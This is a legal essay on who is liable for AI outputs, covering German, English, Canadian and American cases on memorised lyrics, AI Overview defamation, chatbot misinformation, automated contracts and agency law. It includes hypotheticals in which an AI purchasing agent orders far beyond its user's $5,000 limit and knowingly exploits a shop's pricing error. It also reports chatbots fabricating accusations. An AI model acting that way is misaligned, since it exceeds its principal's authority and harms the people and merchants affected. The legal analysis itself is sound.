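GEMA is a German collecting society that licenses music and lyrics for composers, lyricists and publishers. Its lawyers used short prompts to ask ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". They asked for a song's lyrics by title, then for the chorus or the first verse. ChatGPT returned recognisable parts of the lyrics, sometimes mixed with invented lines. It did not search the web, so the words came from the model, which OpenAI had trained on all nine lyrics.

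In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (11 November 2025), the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) found that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics, because training had fixed them in its weights. The court considered ChatGPT's answers separately, since each answer put a further copy in the working memory of the user's device and, through the chat history, on servers that OpenAI provided.

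OpenAI argued that the user was responsible for those further copies. German courts settle such disputes with a concept from criminal law, *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act. A person with that control is a perpetrator, and anyone else can at most be an accessory. The court held that OpenAI had control because it had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the model on them, designed the model's architecture and operated the service. The model therefore generated the specific content of each answer. The court added that a user does not become the copier merely by entering a prompt that triggers the copying, whereas Perplexity argues the opposite in New York.

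The judgment leaves room for the reasoning in the Cablevision case. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, has ruled that the user of an online radio recorder makes the recording, much as Cablevision's customers did. LG München I accepted that ruling but said that OpenAI's models are not recording devices, because the company had largely shaped what they contain. Unlike a recorder, which is empty until the customer records something, ChatGPT's model already contained the lyrics when GEMA's lawyers entered their prompts.

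Attribution also determined which defences were available. German law allows individuals to copy works for private use, but companies cannot rely on that exception. If the court had treated the user as the copier, the exception might have covered her, and GEMA might have had no claim over the copies in the answers.

GEMA also claimed that OpenAI had infringed a separate right in European copyright law by making the lyrics available to the public. OpenAI argued that, like search engines and platforms, it should be liable only if it met extra conditions, such as playing a central role and acting deliberately. The court replied that those conditions exist to extend liability to companies that help other people infringe, and that OpenAI could not use them to reduce its own liability because it had supplied the lyrics itself. The court added that OpenAI would have met the conditions anyway, because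 it had known since 2021 at the latest that its models memorise training data.

The judges put a lot of weight on how simple the prompts were, although GEMA's lawyers sent some of them to customised versions of ChatGPT, after instructing these that they were experts who knew every song lyric and could recite it correctly and in full. Every request for lyrics also named the song, which in the American cases points to the user as the copier. The Munich court treated a title as an open prompt because the user contributes none of the words. The two approaches therefore differ on the kind of request where Perplexity's argument is strongest.

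The court ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose its revenue from the lyrics and to pay damages in an amount yet to be set. It dismissed only the claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by crediting them with altered lyrics, as Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*. The case page *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, which does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

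### Google's overviews and the two kinds of interferer

In January 2026 somebody searched Google for the publishing business "Verlagshaus24" together with the German word for "scam". Above the links, Google displayed an "AI Overview", a short answer that a language model writes from search results. It began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. According to the overview, the company lured customers into unwanted subscriptions, often changed its name and ignored letters. It also included advice not to pay unjustified bills.

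A Munich publishing group and its subsidiary asked for an injunction. They said the overview had confused them with unrelated companies, and supported this with a sworn statement. Their lawyer had complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form. The lawyer filled in the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information.

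German law allows someone whose rights are under attack to demand that an "interferer" stop, without proving fault. LG München I (2026) distinguishes two kinds of interferer in its judgment of 28 May. A direct interferer causes the harm by its own conduct. An indirect interferer willingly contributes to the harm, for example by supporting or exploiting someone else's conduct, despite having the legal power to prevent it. This distinction resembles the American one between direct and secondary liability, but in practice it mainly determines when the company has to act. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that a search engine that only lists other people's pages is an indirect interferer, and is liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation.

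A search company becomes a direct interferer if it makes content its own, which happens when a sensible average user would conclude that the company has taken responsibility for the content. The Federal Court of Justice has told judges to be cautious about finding this. Google denied making the content its own, saying the overview only presented information from other websites.

The court disagreed, partly because of how the overview was written. The overview answered the question with a "Yes", summarised the results in its own words and arranged them under headings that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court's main reason, however, was that the overview made claims found on none of those pages. No source connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of frequently changing names. The source that Google displayed first was a law firm's warning about somebody else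 and did not mention the publishers. The court held Google responsible for the results because it had introduced the system and was the only party with any influence over its algorithms.

Google relied on a 2018 decision in which the Federal Court of Justice had protected search engines from a general duty to check the pages they list. It did so because nobody could use the internet without search engines, and because their operators have no contact with the pages' authors. LG München I found that neither reason applied to overviews, because links already make the internet usable without them and Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

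The court also worried that the publishers would have no remedy. They could not sue the linked websites, which had not made the false claims. If Google had to act only when a violation was obvious, nobody would be liable for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove. A liability gap is not normally a reason to attribute a statement to someone, but the argument works here because the court already had other grounds for treating the statement as Google's.

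### Why "users can check" failed

Google's lawyers argued that users could check the overview by following the links and knew, in the translation reported by DW, that "AI-generated information should not be trusted blindly". This mattered legally because Google would not have taken responsibility for the overview's content if users saw it as a rough digest of other people's pages.

The court accepted that users could check the links but thought this irrelevant. A person who makes a false statement is still liable even if the listener could have looked it up. German press law already applies this principle where people read only the front page of a newspaper. If a headline makes sense on its own, the publisher cannot rely on a correction inside. The overview also made sense on its own, and it carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that overviews would lose much of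 the usefulness Google claimed for them if users had to check every link.

That reply is persuasive about the overview these users saw, but it may not apply to a different product. If the court's statement about the missing warning is taken at face value, a prominent notice beside each claim might change how an average user understands that claim. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would probably not be enough, because it would give the reader no reason to doubt one accusation more than another.

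The court also said it might be appropriate to require Google to check an overview only after a complaint, but it did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. If later courts adopt that suggestion, a company could be a direct interferer and still have no duty to act until somebody complained, although the violation would no longer have to be obvious.

The court's treatment of free speech is in some tension with its holding that the overview was Google's own statement. It gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm produced the text, which did not express anybody's conviction. Google could fairly object that it was being held liable as an author without getting an author's full speech protection. The court answered that Google offers overviews mainly as a business, and that an opinion based on false facts deserves little protection whoever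 holds it.

The injunction carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishing group lost on two of the ten statements it complained about. According to PPC Land, a news site about digital advertising, one was a claim about a debt collector that the publishers had not disproved, and the other did not appear in either overview. Neither was rejected because it couldn't be attributed to the company. PPC Land reports that the ruling is preliminary and open to appeal. The published judgment doesn't name an appeal court, and there appears to have been no appeal decision by early December 2026.

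Other German courts have taken a similar approach. Vetrugno cites a Hamburg ruling of September 2025 on a chatbot's fabrication and a May 2026 ruling by the appeal court in Hamm under unfair competition law. A Frankfurt court also accepted in 2025 that Google could be liable for a false overview, although the surgeon who sued lost because the overview was not false. Vetrugno calls this a convergence, but so far it is only among lower courts. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could confirm or reject the approach for the whole country.

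### Watermarks and an airline's chatbot

A week before the GEMA judgment, the English High Court considered a similar argument in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025). Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, sometimes produced pictures with distorted versions of the watermarks that Getty puts on its photographs. Getty said this infringed its trade marks, which required it to show that Stability itself was using the marks. Stability replied that the user controlled each picture through the prompt.

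Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that reply. The watermarks appeared because they were on the training pictures, and Stability, not the user, controlled the training data. Few users are likely to ask for a watermark. She found only limited trade mark infringement, in older versions of the model. Getty had dropped its copyright claim over the generated pictures during the trial, so she did not decide who makes the copy when a user requests a protected photograph.

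Smith and the Munich court in the GEMA case both attributed the output to the company, although the Munich court held that ChatGPT's model contained the lyrics and Smith held that Stable Diffusion's model did not contain Getty's photographs. A court can therefore hold a company responsible for an output because the company chose the training data, even if the model stores no copy of that data.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on Air Canada's website gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about fares when he was booking a flight after his grandmother's death. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page of the website that said passengers could not claim the reduction after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution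 Tribunal, an online body that hears small claims.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It said the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on that website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of the website. The defence that users can check the output failed in Canada too, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another.

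Moffatt won about C$650 in damages, and the ruling does not bind other courts. Attribution was easier than in Munich, because a customer who asks an airline's chatbot about fares naturally takes the answer to be the airline's. Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, so besides attributing the chatbot's answer to Air Canada, the tribunal had to find that the company had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Whether a chatbot's promise can form a contract is a separate question.

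### What Walters v. OpenAI decided

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told the journalist Frederick Riehl that a gun-rights group had accused Walters of embezzlement. Riehl had given ChatGPT a link to a real lawsuit, which had nothing to do with Walters, and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first said that it could not open the link, then summarized a case that did not exist. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and did not publish it.

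In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason, of a trial court in Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three grounds, each of which was enough to defeat the claim:

- The output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and he had material that contradicted the summary.
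- Walters could not prove fault. He had no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and as a public figure he needed to show that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.
- He could not recover damages. He admitted that the statement had caused him no actual harm, and he had not asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a court can award punitive damages.

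None of these grounds depends on who made the statement. Cason did not rule that the words were Riehl's because he typed the prompt, or that they were nobody's because a machine wrote them. She did not rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. OpenAI can cite the case for the value of warnings and the difficulty of proving fault, but not to establish that someone other than the operator is the author of a chatbot's output, or that it has no author.

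Warnings helped OpenAI in Georgia, but Google's links did not help it in Munich. Much of the difference comes from the facts. The Georgia case concerned one reader, Riehl, who had seen specific warnings and had reason to doubt the answer. The Munich court considered an average member of the public who saw a confident "Yes" above the search results.

The plaintiffs also sought different remedies. Walters wanted damages, so he had to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system it knew could invent facts. Cason replied that this would make the company liable for every error, however careful it had been. The publishers in Munich wanted an order to stop, which a German court can issue against a defendant who is not at fault. A court could therefore attribute a false statement to the company and still agree with Cason that the company owes no damages for it.

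### When the prompt supplies the content

The users in the Munich cases contributed little more than a song title or a company name, so the German courts' reasoning is harder to apply when the prompt itself contains the protected or false material.

The closest test so far is GEMA's suit against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. LG München I (2026) decided the case on 31 July, in the same chamber that had ruled against OpenAI. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the complete original lyrics of five pop songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", along with the title and a general style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They did the same for "Mambo No. 5". Suno then generated recordings in which the original music was recognisable.

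Suno argued that GEMA had caused the copying with its own prompts. The court held that copying the music was still Suno's act, because the prompts contained no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. GEMA's claim covered only the music, so the court did not have to decide who had copied the lyrics. Under the court's reasoning, it should be the user, because the user supplied the lyrics and Suno's training played no part in putting them in the recording.

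A more difficult fact for GEMA was that its team had entered the prompt for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" 176 times and the one for "Big in Japan" 124 times. Such repetition could help a defendant in an American court, but it did not sway LG München I because the prompts never changed, and repeating an identical prompt contributes nothing more to the melody. The court suggested that the outcome might be different if a user kept revising a prompt to steer the output towards a particular result, which is the clearest indication so far of what it means by a "provoked" output.

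This distinction is coherent, but it arguably understates the lyrics' effect on the output. Suno had trained its model on recordings linked to their titles, genres and lyrics. Full lyrics and a title may therefore lead the model to a particular tune almost as directly as a catalogue number would. A person who enters them probably wants a cover version, and the court mentioned online tutorials on how to make one. Under Pager's approach, that user would infringe alongside the company. The Munich court did not need to consider this because nobody had sued a user.

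The paragraphs on persistence are in the part of the judgment that applies American law, because Suno had trained its model in the United States and relied on fair use. The court concluded that Suno's "material contribution" to the recordings made it a direct infringer under American law. That phrase is surprising because American courts used it for contributory infringement until *Cox*. The court also did not discuss the Cablevision ruling in its short passage on attribution. A New York judge is unlikely to find that passage a reliable guide to American law, although she could still adopt its argument about who determined the music.

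The table applies the Munich reasoning to different prompts. The last three results are inferences, because no German court has decided them.

| What the user supplied | What the system supplied | Whose content it is |
|---|---|---|
| A song title | The lyrics, from the model | The company's (*GEMA v. OpenAI*) |
| A company name and the word "scam" | False claims found in no source | The company's (Google) |
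| Full lyrics and a general style | The music | The company's, for the music (*GEMA v. Suno*) |
| A complete article, to repeat or reformat | Nothing protected | Probably the user's |
| An instruction to write a named accusation | The wording | Probably the user's |
| A false article, to summarise | A new wording of the same claims | Unclear |

If a user pastes in an article and asks for it back with the spelling corrected, all of the company's contributions in the GEMA case are irrelevant, because the company did not select the article or train the model to recite it. The system resembles the online radio recorder, whose user makes the copy. Similarly, if a user tells a chatbot to write a letter accusing her neighbour of theft, no sensible reader would think the company was accusing him. She would also be the one sending the letter.

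Liability is harder to decide when an AI system summarizes a false article. The Munich court held Google liable mainly because the overview's claims appeared in no source, and that reason would not apply here. The person defamed could also sue the article's author, so they would have less need for a claim against the company. But the summary would still be in the system's own words and structure, and if it began with "Yes" it would endorse the accusation. The outcome may depend largely on who chose the source, because a user who pastes in an article knows where its claims come from, while a person reading a search overview sees an answer based on pages that Google selected.

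In the Google case the word "scam" was also part of the prompt, and Google's autocomplete had suggested it. LG München I did not rely on that suggestion to attribute the overview to Google. It said the dispute was about the answer, not the search term. When a user asks whether a company is running a scam, a system that replies "Yes" turns the user's suspicion into an assertion. By that reasoning, a leading question would not make the answer the user's.

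A request for a named newspaper article does not fit neatly into either group. If the system fetches the article from the web, the text comes from neither the user nor the training data, so half of the reasons for holding OpenAI liable no longer apply. The remaining reasons are that the company designed and operates a service that finds and quotes articles.

The European Union's highest court is considering this question in *Like Company v. Google*. A Hungarian publisher says Google's Gemini chatbot reproduced its articles. According to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*, a Hungarian court asked the EU court whether such a copy is attributable to the chatbot's provider when the user's prompt quotes or refers to the article.

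On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised that a chatbot's retrieval and reuse of press articles can infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). His opinion does not bind the court. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) considers the technical copies made during retrieval separately from the answer the user sees, and treats some of those copies as freely permitted. The judges were still deliberating in late November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Their ruling will bind the Munich courts where it interprets EU law, and could therefore change how those courts treat a prompt that already contains part of the article.

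## When software makes a contract or acts on someone's behalf

Air Canada lost to Jake Moffatt because it carelessly gave him wrong information about fares through its chatbot. He might instead have argued that the chatbot offered him a refund and that he accepted by buying the ticket. A court would then have had to decide whether a company can make a contract through software when none of its employees knew about the offer. American statutes have allowed this since around 2000, by treating the software as a tool of the person who uses it. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has different limits, which matter most when the software does something its user never wanted.

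### How one person acts for another

In agency law, a legal agent acts on behalf of a principal. The main American account of the rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of judge-made law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Courts often follow it, although it is not a statute. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the relationship begins when the principal shows that she wants the agent to act for her and under her control, and the agent agrees.

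Suppose a restaurant owner asks a friend to buy wine for her and spend no more than $5,000. If he agrees, he has actual authority, which comes from what the principal (the owner) has communicated to the agent (the friend). Some of it is express, such as the instruction to buy wine. The rest is implied, such as permission to arrange delivery, and can also arise from her having let him do similar things before. When he orders $4,000 of wine in her name, the contract is between her and the merchant, and he owes nothing under it.

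If the friend orders $20,000 of wine, he exceeds his actual authority. The merchant can then rely only on apparent authority, which depends on what the owner, as principal, led the merchant to believe. If she had once told the merchant that her friend did all her buying, she would have to pay despite her private limit. But if the merchant has never heard from her, the friend's own assurances are not enough, and she can refuse the wine. The merchant can then sue the friend, because by ordering in her name he implicitly promised that he had the authority.

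The owner can also ratify the purchase. If she learns what her friend did and keeps the wine, the law treats the purchase as if she had authorised it from the start.

Vicarious liability is a separate rule that makes employers liable only for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. An employer can be liable even for a wrong it had forbidden. A courier company is liable when its driver runs a red light on a delivery, but probably not when he does so while using the van for a holiday. English courts also apply the rule to relationships "akin to employment", as the technology law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *You're Only Liable Twice*.

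### Why software is not a legal agent

The Restatement's comments say that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that programs are instrumentalities of the people who use them. This follows from the definition of agency, which requires two persons who both consent. An AI system can produce the words "I agree", but without legal personality it cannot take on an agent's duties of loyalty and obedience.

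Software cannot be either party to an agency relationship, however capable it is. The obstacle is not a lack of intelligence or maturity, since a sixteen-year-old can generally act as a legal agent even though she could get out of most contracts she made for herself.

| Element | Human agent | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The agent agrees to act | Missing, because software cannot take on a duty |
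| Control | The principal gives instructions | Usually present, through instructions and permissions |
| Actual authority | Depends on what the principal told the agent | The instructions exist, but there is no legal agent to hold the authority |
| Apparent authority | Depends on what the principal led others to believe | A business can create a similar impression by putting a chatbot on its website |
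| Ratification | The principal knowingly accepts an unauthorised act | The user can keep the goods, probably with the same result |
| Employer's liability | An employee commits a wrong at work | Missing, because software is not an employee and cannot commit a wrong |

This classification may put the restaurant owner in a worse position. Suppose she gives an AI agent the same instruction and the same $5,000 limit, and it orders $20,000 of wine from a merchant she has never dealt with. If the AI were a legal agent, a court would ask whether she had authorised the order or led the merchant to think she had. If it is a tool, the court may ask only who was using it, because a user cannot argue that a tool exceeded its authority. The Restatement's comments take the same approach to a program that malfunctions in a way neither its designer nor its user expected.

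In practice the difference is often smaller, because an AI agent tends to order through its user's account and saved payment card. If the owner had given her friend the same login, the merchant could argue that she had made him appear authorised. The difference is greatest when the AI agent approaches a merchant who doesn't know the user and can rely only on the messages the agent generates.

Many lawyers expect courts to ask about authority anyway. Frankfurt Kurnit suggest that a user's commands, settings and "permission toggles" could be evidence of express authority, and that implied authority might arise if she repeatedly lets the software do a certain kind of task without intervening. Baker McKenzie would look at the permissions and credentials a company gave its AI agent, and at how the company presented the agent's authority to others. These questions are sensible, but they are hard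 to reconcile with the Restatement's view that a program has no authority and so cannot exceed it.

### The contract statutes

The main American statute on automated contracts is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted as a model for state legislatures. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without an individual reviewing each step. Despite the name, the official comments call such a program a tool with "no independent volition of its own" and for that reason make the person who employs it responsible for the results. In copyright law, the same lack of volition has caused much trouble.

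Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* reproduces this wording unchanged as state law. A contract normally requires the parties to intend it, and according to the comments, that intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". For example, a car maker that programs its computer to order parts when stocks run low has decided in advance to buy them.

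That explanation works well for a fixed rule about stock levels. It is harder to apply to the Law Commission's holiday-booking agent, which picks the hotel itself. One could say the user intended to accept whatever the software chose. That is plausible for a hotel within her budget, but much less so for one at ten times the price.

Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person". According to the comments, this includes acts of the person's human and electronic agents, so nobody can attribute an order to the machine itself. Their example is a computer programmed to order goods "within particular parameters". The restaurant owner could argue that a $20,000 order was outside her parameters. The merchant would answer that, under the same comments, the user of a tool is responsible for its results, and that section 9 does not change the existing rules of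 attribution. Neither argument is clearly right, because the drafters were describing software that could not go outside its parameters.

The drafters anticipated this problem. They wrote in the comments that, within the Act's useful life, software might learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically". If so, courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent to take account of its new abilities. The drafters did not say whether that should make users more or less responsible.

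UETA also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's software. Suppose a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's website, and the site gives her no chance to correct the error. She can cancel the order if she tells the seller promptly, follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods and has not benefited from them. If her own AI agent orders 1,000, the rule does not apply because she did not make the error herself, and she must rely on the ordinary law of mistake. A confirmation screen offers her little protection, since the agent that made the error may also click "confirm".

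The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 applies nationwide, including in New York. Baker McKenzie explains that it prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract merely because electronic agents helped to form it, provided that their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define when an electronic agent's action is legally attributable to a person, which leaves that question to other law.

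### The United Nations model law and unexpected output

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted newer rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024 and has published them with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The UN General Assembly recommended the Model Law to governments that December, but it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Unlike UETA, it was written with modern AI in mind, and its definition covers "non-deterministic" systems, whose output nobody can predict exactly from the input.

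Article 7 attributes a system's action by the procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide says this should be the person with the strongest link to the action, and suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the particular action. A company that provides the system as a service is not necessarily the user, so a restaurant owner who rents an AI purchasing agent from a software firm would probably count as the person placing the order.

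She also cannot avoid attribution "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected". UNCITRAL separates whose action it was from the legal consequences, so she may have placed the order and still have a defence, such as mistake.

Article 8 offers a specific defence for unexpected actions. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if two conditions are met:

- the party who used the system could not reasonably have expected the action;
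- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

For the first condition, a court would consider the type of transaction, the parties' past dealings and what the user had been able to learn about the system, not what the user privately hoped it would do. The second condition protects an innocent merchant. If a restaurant normally buys ten cases of wine and its AI agent orders ten thousand, the merchant should suspect a mistake. But a $20,000 order from a new customer may look normal, and the customer would then have to pay for it.

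Article 8 is optional, and parties can agree that it will not apply. Some delegates thought a special rule was unnecessary because contract law already deals with mistakes, and they feared it might interfere with national law. A large marketplace could exclude the rule in its standard terms, which would leave customers with little protection when their own AI agents malfunction.

### An algorithm that sold at 250 times the market price

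The best-known case about an automated contract that went wrong is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). On 19 April 2017, a trading firm called B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin in thirteen trades on a cryptocurrency exchange. Its software sold each ether for 10 bitcoin or very slightly less, about 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 gave up roughly 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, and received 3,093 bitcoin.

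No human on either side chose that price at the time. The trades resulted from a chain of automatic steps.

1. Quoine ran the exchange and also placed most of the routine orders that kept its market active. On 13 April it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, so the program stopped placing new orders.
2. Over the next six days the exchange's list of open orders dwindled.
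3. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.
4. B2C2's software normally worked out its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. When it found too few, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin, which the firm's director, Maxime Boonen, had written into the program so that it would never stop for lack of a price.
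5. The exchange matched the customers' orders with B2C2's.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, relying on a term that made completed orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 could not take advantage of their mistake.

Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knows it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake, provided that party behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what somebody knew, and nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades when they happened.

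The majority of the court looked to the programmer. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so on 19 April it did only what Boonen had written it to do. Quoine wanted the court to ask whether the traders would have agreed to such a price if they had met face to face. The majority thought this artificial, because the traders had chosen to trade through algorithms and had not kept a right to review the results.

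The question was therefore whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that an offer at 10 bitcoin "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and had written the program to exploit that. His knowledge was relevant from the time he wrote the program until the contract was made. So the rule can still apply to somebody who discovers a counterparty's mistake after the program is written and deliberately leaves it running.

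Boonen had not done this. He had reduced the fallback price twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He knew the software might offer ether at that price but thought it unlikely that anyone would accept. He knew nothing of Quoine's error. The trial judge had called his programming opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed. B2C2 won its contract claim but lost a separate claim that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust.

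The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about the terms of the trades. The judges acknowledged that this might have been enough to defeat at least part of Quoine's case, so their test of the programmer's knowledge was less essential to the result than the attention it has received suggests.

### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge who sat on the Singapore court for this case, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term in the strict sense, since the computers had followed their instructions. But he reasoned that any human trader who saw the trades would have recognised a fundamental mistake, so he asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances when the trades took place.

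The evidence was an email that Boonen sent Quoine the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority thought it came too late to prove what B2C2 knew at the time and suggested that Boonen had not planned to exploit anybody. Mance took it to show that B2C2 recognised the mistake as soon as a human looked. He thought a court should be able to undo an automated trade in that situation if nobody had suffered by relying on it, no outsider had acquired rights and the mistake was easy to reverse.

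Mance's approach gives the more natural answer on these facts. B2C2 received a windfall it had never seriously expected, and a human trader who accepted the same price knowing of the error might well have lost the case. But the majority had good reason to worry about certainty. B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that this prevented a reversal, but in a busier market the goods may be resold many times before a person notices the error. The majority's rule also put the risk on people who could manage it, at least in this case, because Quoine had caused the problem and its customers might have had a claim against it.

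### Whose knowledge counts when nobody wrote the rule

The majority limited its test to deterministic programs. A language model's behaviour comes from training, so there is no written rule to trace back to a programmer's intentions.

Suppose a shop lists a $2,000 laptop for $20 by mistake. A user has told her AI agent to find things she can resell at a profit, and it buys fifty of the laptops while she is asleep. A human buyer who realised that the price was wrong could not hold the shop to it. But the developer's engineers trained a general model and knew nothing about the laptops, the operator wrote only general shopping instructions, and the user wanted bargains but never saw this listing. A court looking for a person who knew about the mistake may find none.

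The AI agent might even have recorded that the price was probably an error and that it should buy quickly. Under agency law, what a human agent learns while doing his job generally counts as the principal's knowledge, so the shop could use what the buyer realised against his employer. That rule does not apply to tools. The AI agent's record would be evidence of how the system worked, but no person had read it, so the user could truthfully say that she did not know about the error.

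This gives users a reason not to look. The scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, whom the Court of Appeal quoted, objected similarly to the trial judge's reasoning. They argued that if knowledge at the moment of contracting is essential, a party who trades by algorithm can never have it, so the law of mistake would never apply to that party.

The majority responded by asking about types of mistake instead of particular ones, and about the intentions of "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer. A court could adapt this approach to learned behaviour. A user who tells her AI agent to search for pricing errors intends to exploit them, even if she doesn't know which shops will make them. The case is harder if she asks only for profitable deals. The agent's operator may know from testing that it exploits obvious errors, but the operator's knowledge is not necessarily hers.

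UNCITRAL considered a general rule for inferring a person's state of mind when software makes a contract, based on the system's design and the circumstances in which the person used it. The delegates dropped the idea because knowledge and intention are relevant to contract law in too many different ways, and they left the question to judges.

It may be better to ask what a reasonable person in the user's position would have realised on seeing the transaction. This is close to Mance's question, and it does not require anyone to explain how the model made its choice. Article 8 takes a similar approach. If a court decided that the shop could not reasonably have expected its system to sell at $20, and the buyer ought to have known that, she could not rely on the sale. It could still be argued whether she "ought to have known" about something that happened while she slept, but she could no longer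 win simply because she wasn't watching.

### When the software company is the legal agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California applied agency law in an unusual way. Workday supplies software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley alleged that the software had rejected him for more than a hundred jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer for any of those jobs, so it argued that employment discrimination law did not apply to it.

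In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed most of Mobley's claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, so Workday itself could be liable if the employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. She distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet, which an employer might also use to sort applicants but which is not involved in deciding who gets through.

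Workday was the alleged agent in the ruling, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Frankfurt Kurnit describe the ruling less accurately when they say, in part, that the AI tools could function as the employer's agent. Because Workday is a company, it can consent, owe duties and pay damages, so the ruling avoids the obstacle that prevents software from being an agent.

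In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim as a group. The case does not appear to have gone to trial by early December 2026, so no court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

The same reasoning could be useful in contract law. If the firm that runs a purchasing agent were the restaurant owner's legal agent, her $5,000 limit would matter again. The firm would have exceeded its authority by ordering $20,000 of wine, and the merchant, who had heard nothing from the owner, could sue the firm. This would often be fair, because the firm can test its software and insure against its errors.

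However, the argument extends *Mobley* considerably, because that case depended on statutes that mention agents. A firm would say that it rents out a tool and never agreed to act for anyone, and its terms of service would probably confirm this. It would also resist the other consequences of being an agent, such as owing its principal loyalty, which would make it difficult to accept payments from shops whose products its software recommends.

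### Should agency law apply by analogy?

Some writers would apply the rules of agency to software without claiming that it consents. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued for this in their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. Under their approach, a contract made by software would bind its user if it fell within the authority she had given the software or had led others to believe it had. The blog Technology's Legal Edge took a similar view of English law in May 2025, suggesting that courts might treat AI agents like employees or human agents because the reasons for distinguishing between humans and machines were growing weaker. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has since been more sceptical about making a company vicariously liable for an AI system.

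The analogy is attractive because agency law was built for helpers who use their own judgment. It lets a person delegate a task without accepting every possible result, and it protects outsiders according to what that person led them to believe. Applying it to AI agents would also let courts treat information in the agent's record as the user's knowledge, which would solve much of the problem with the mispriced laptops.

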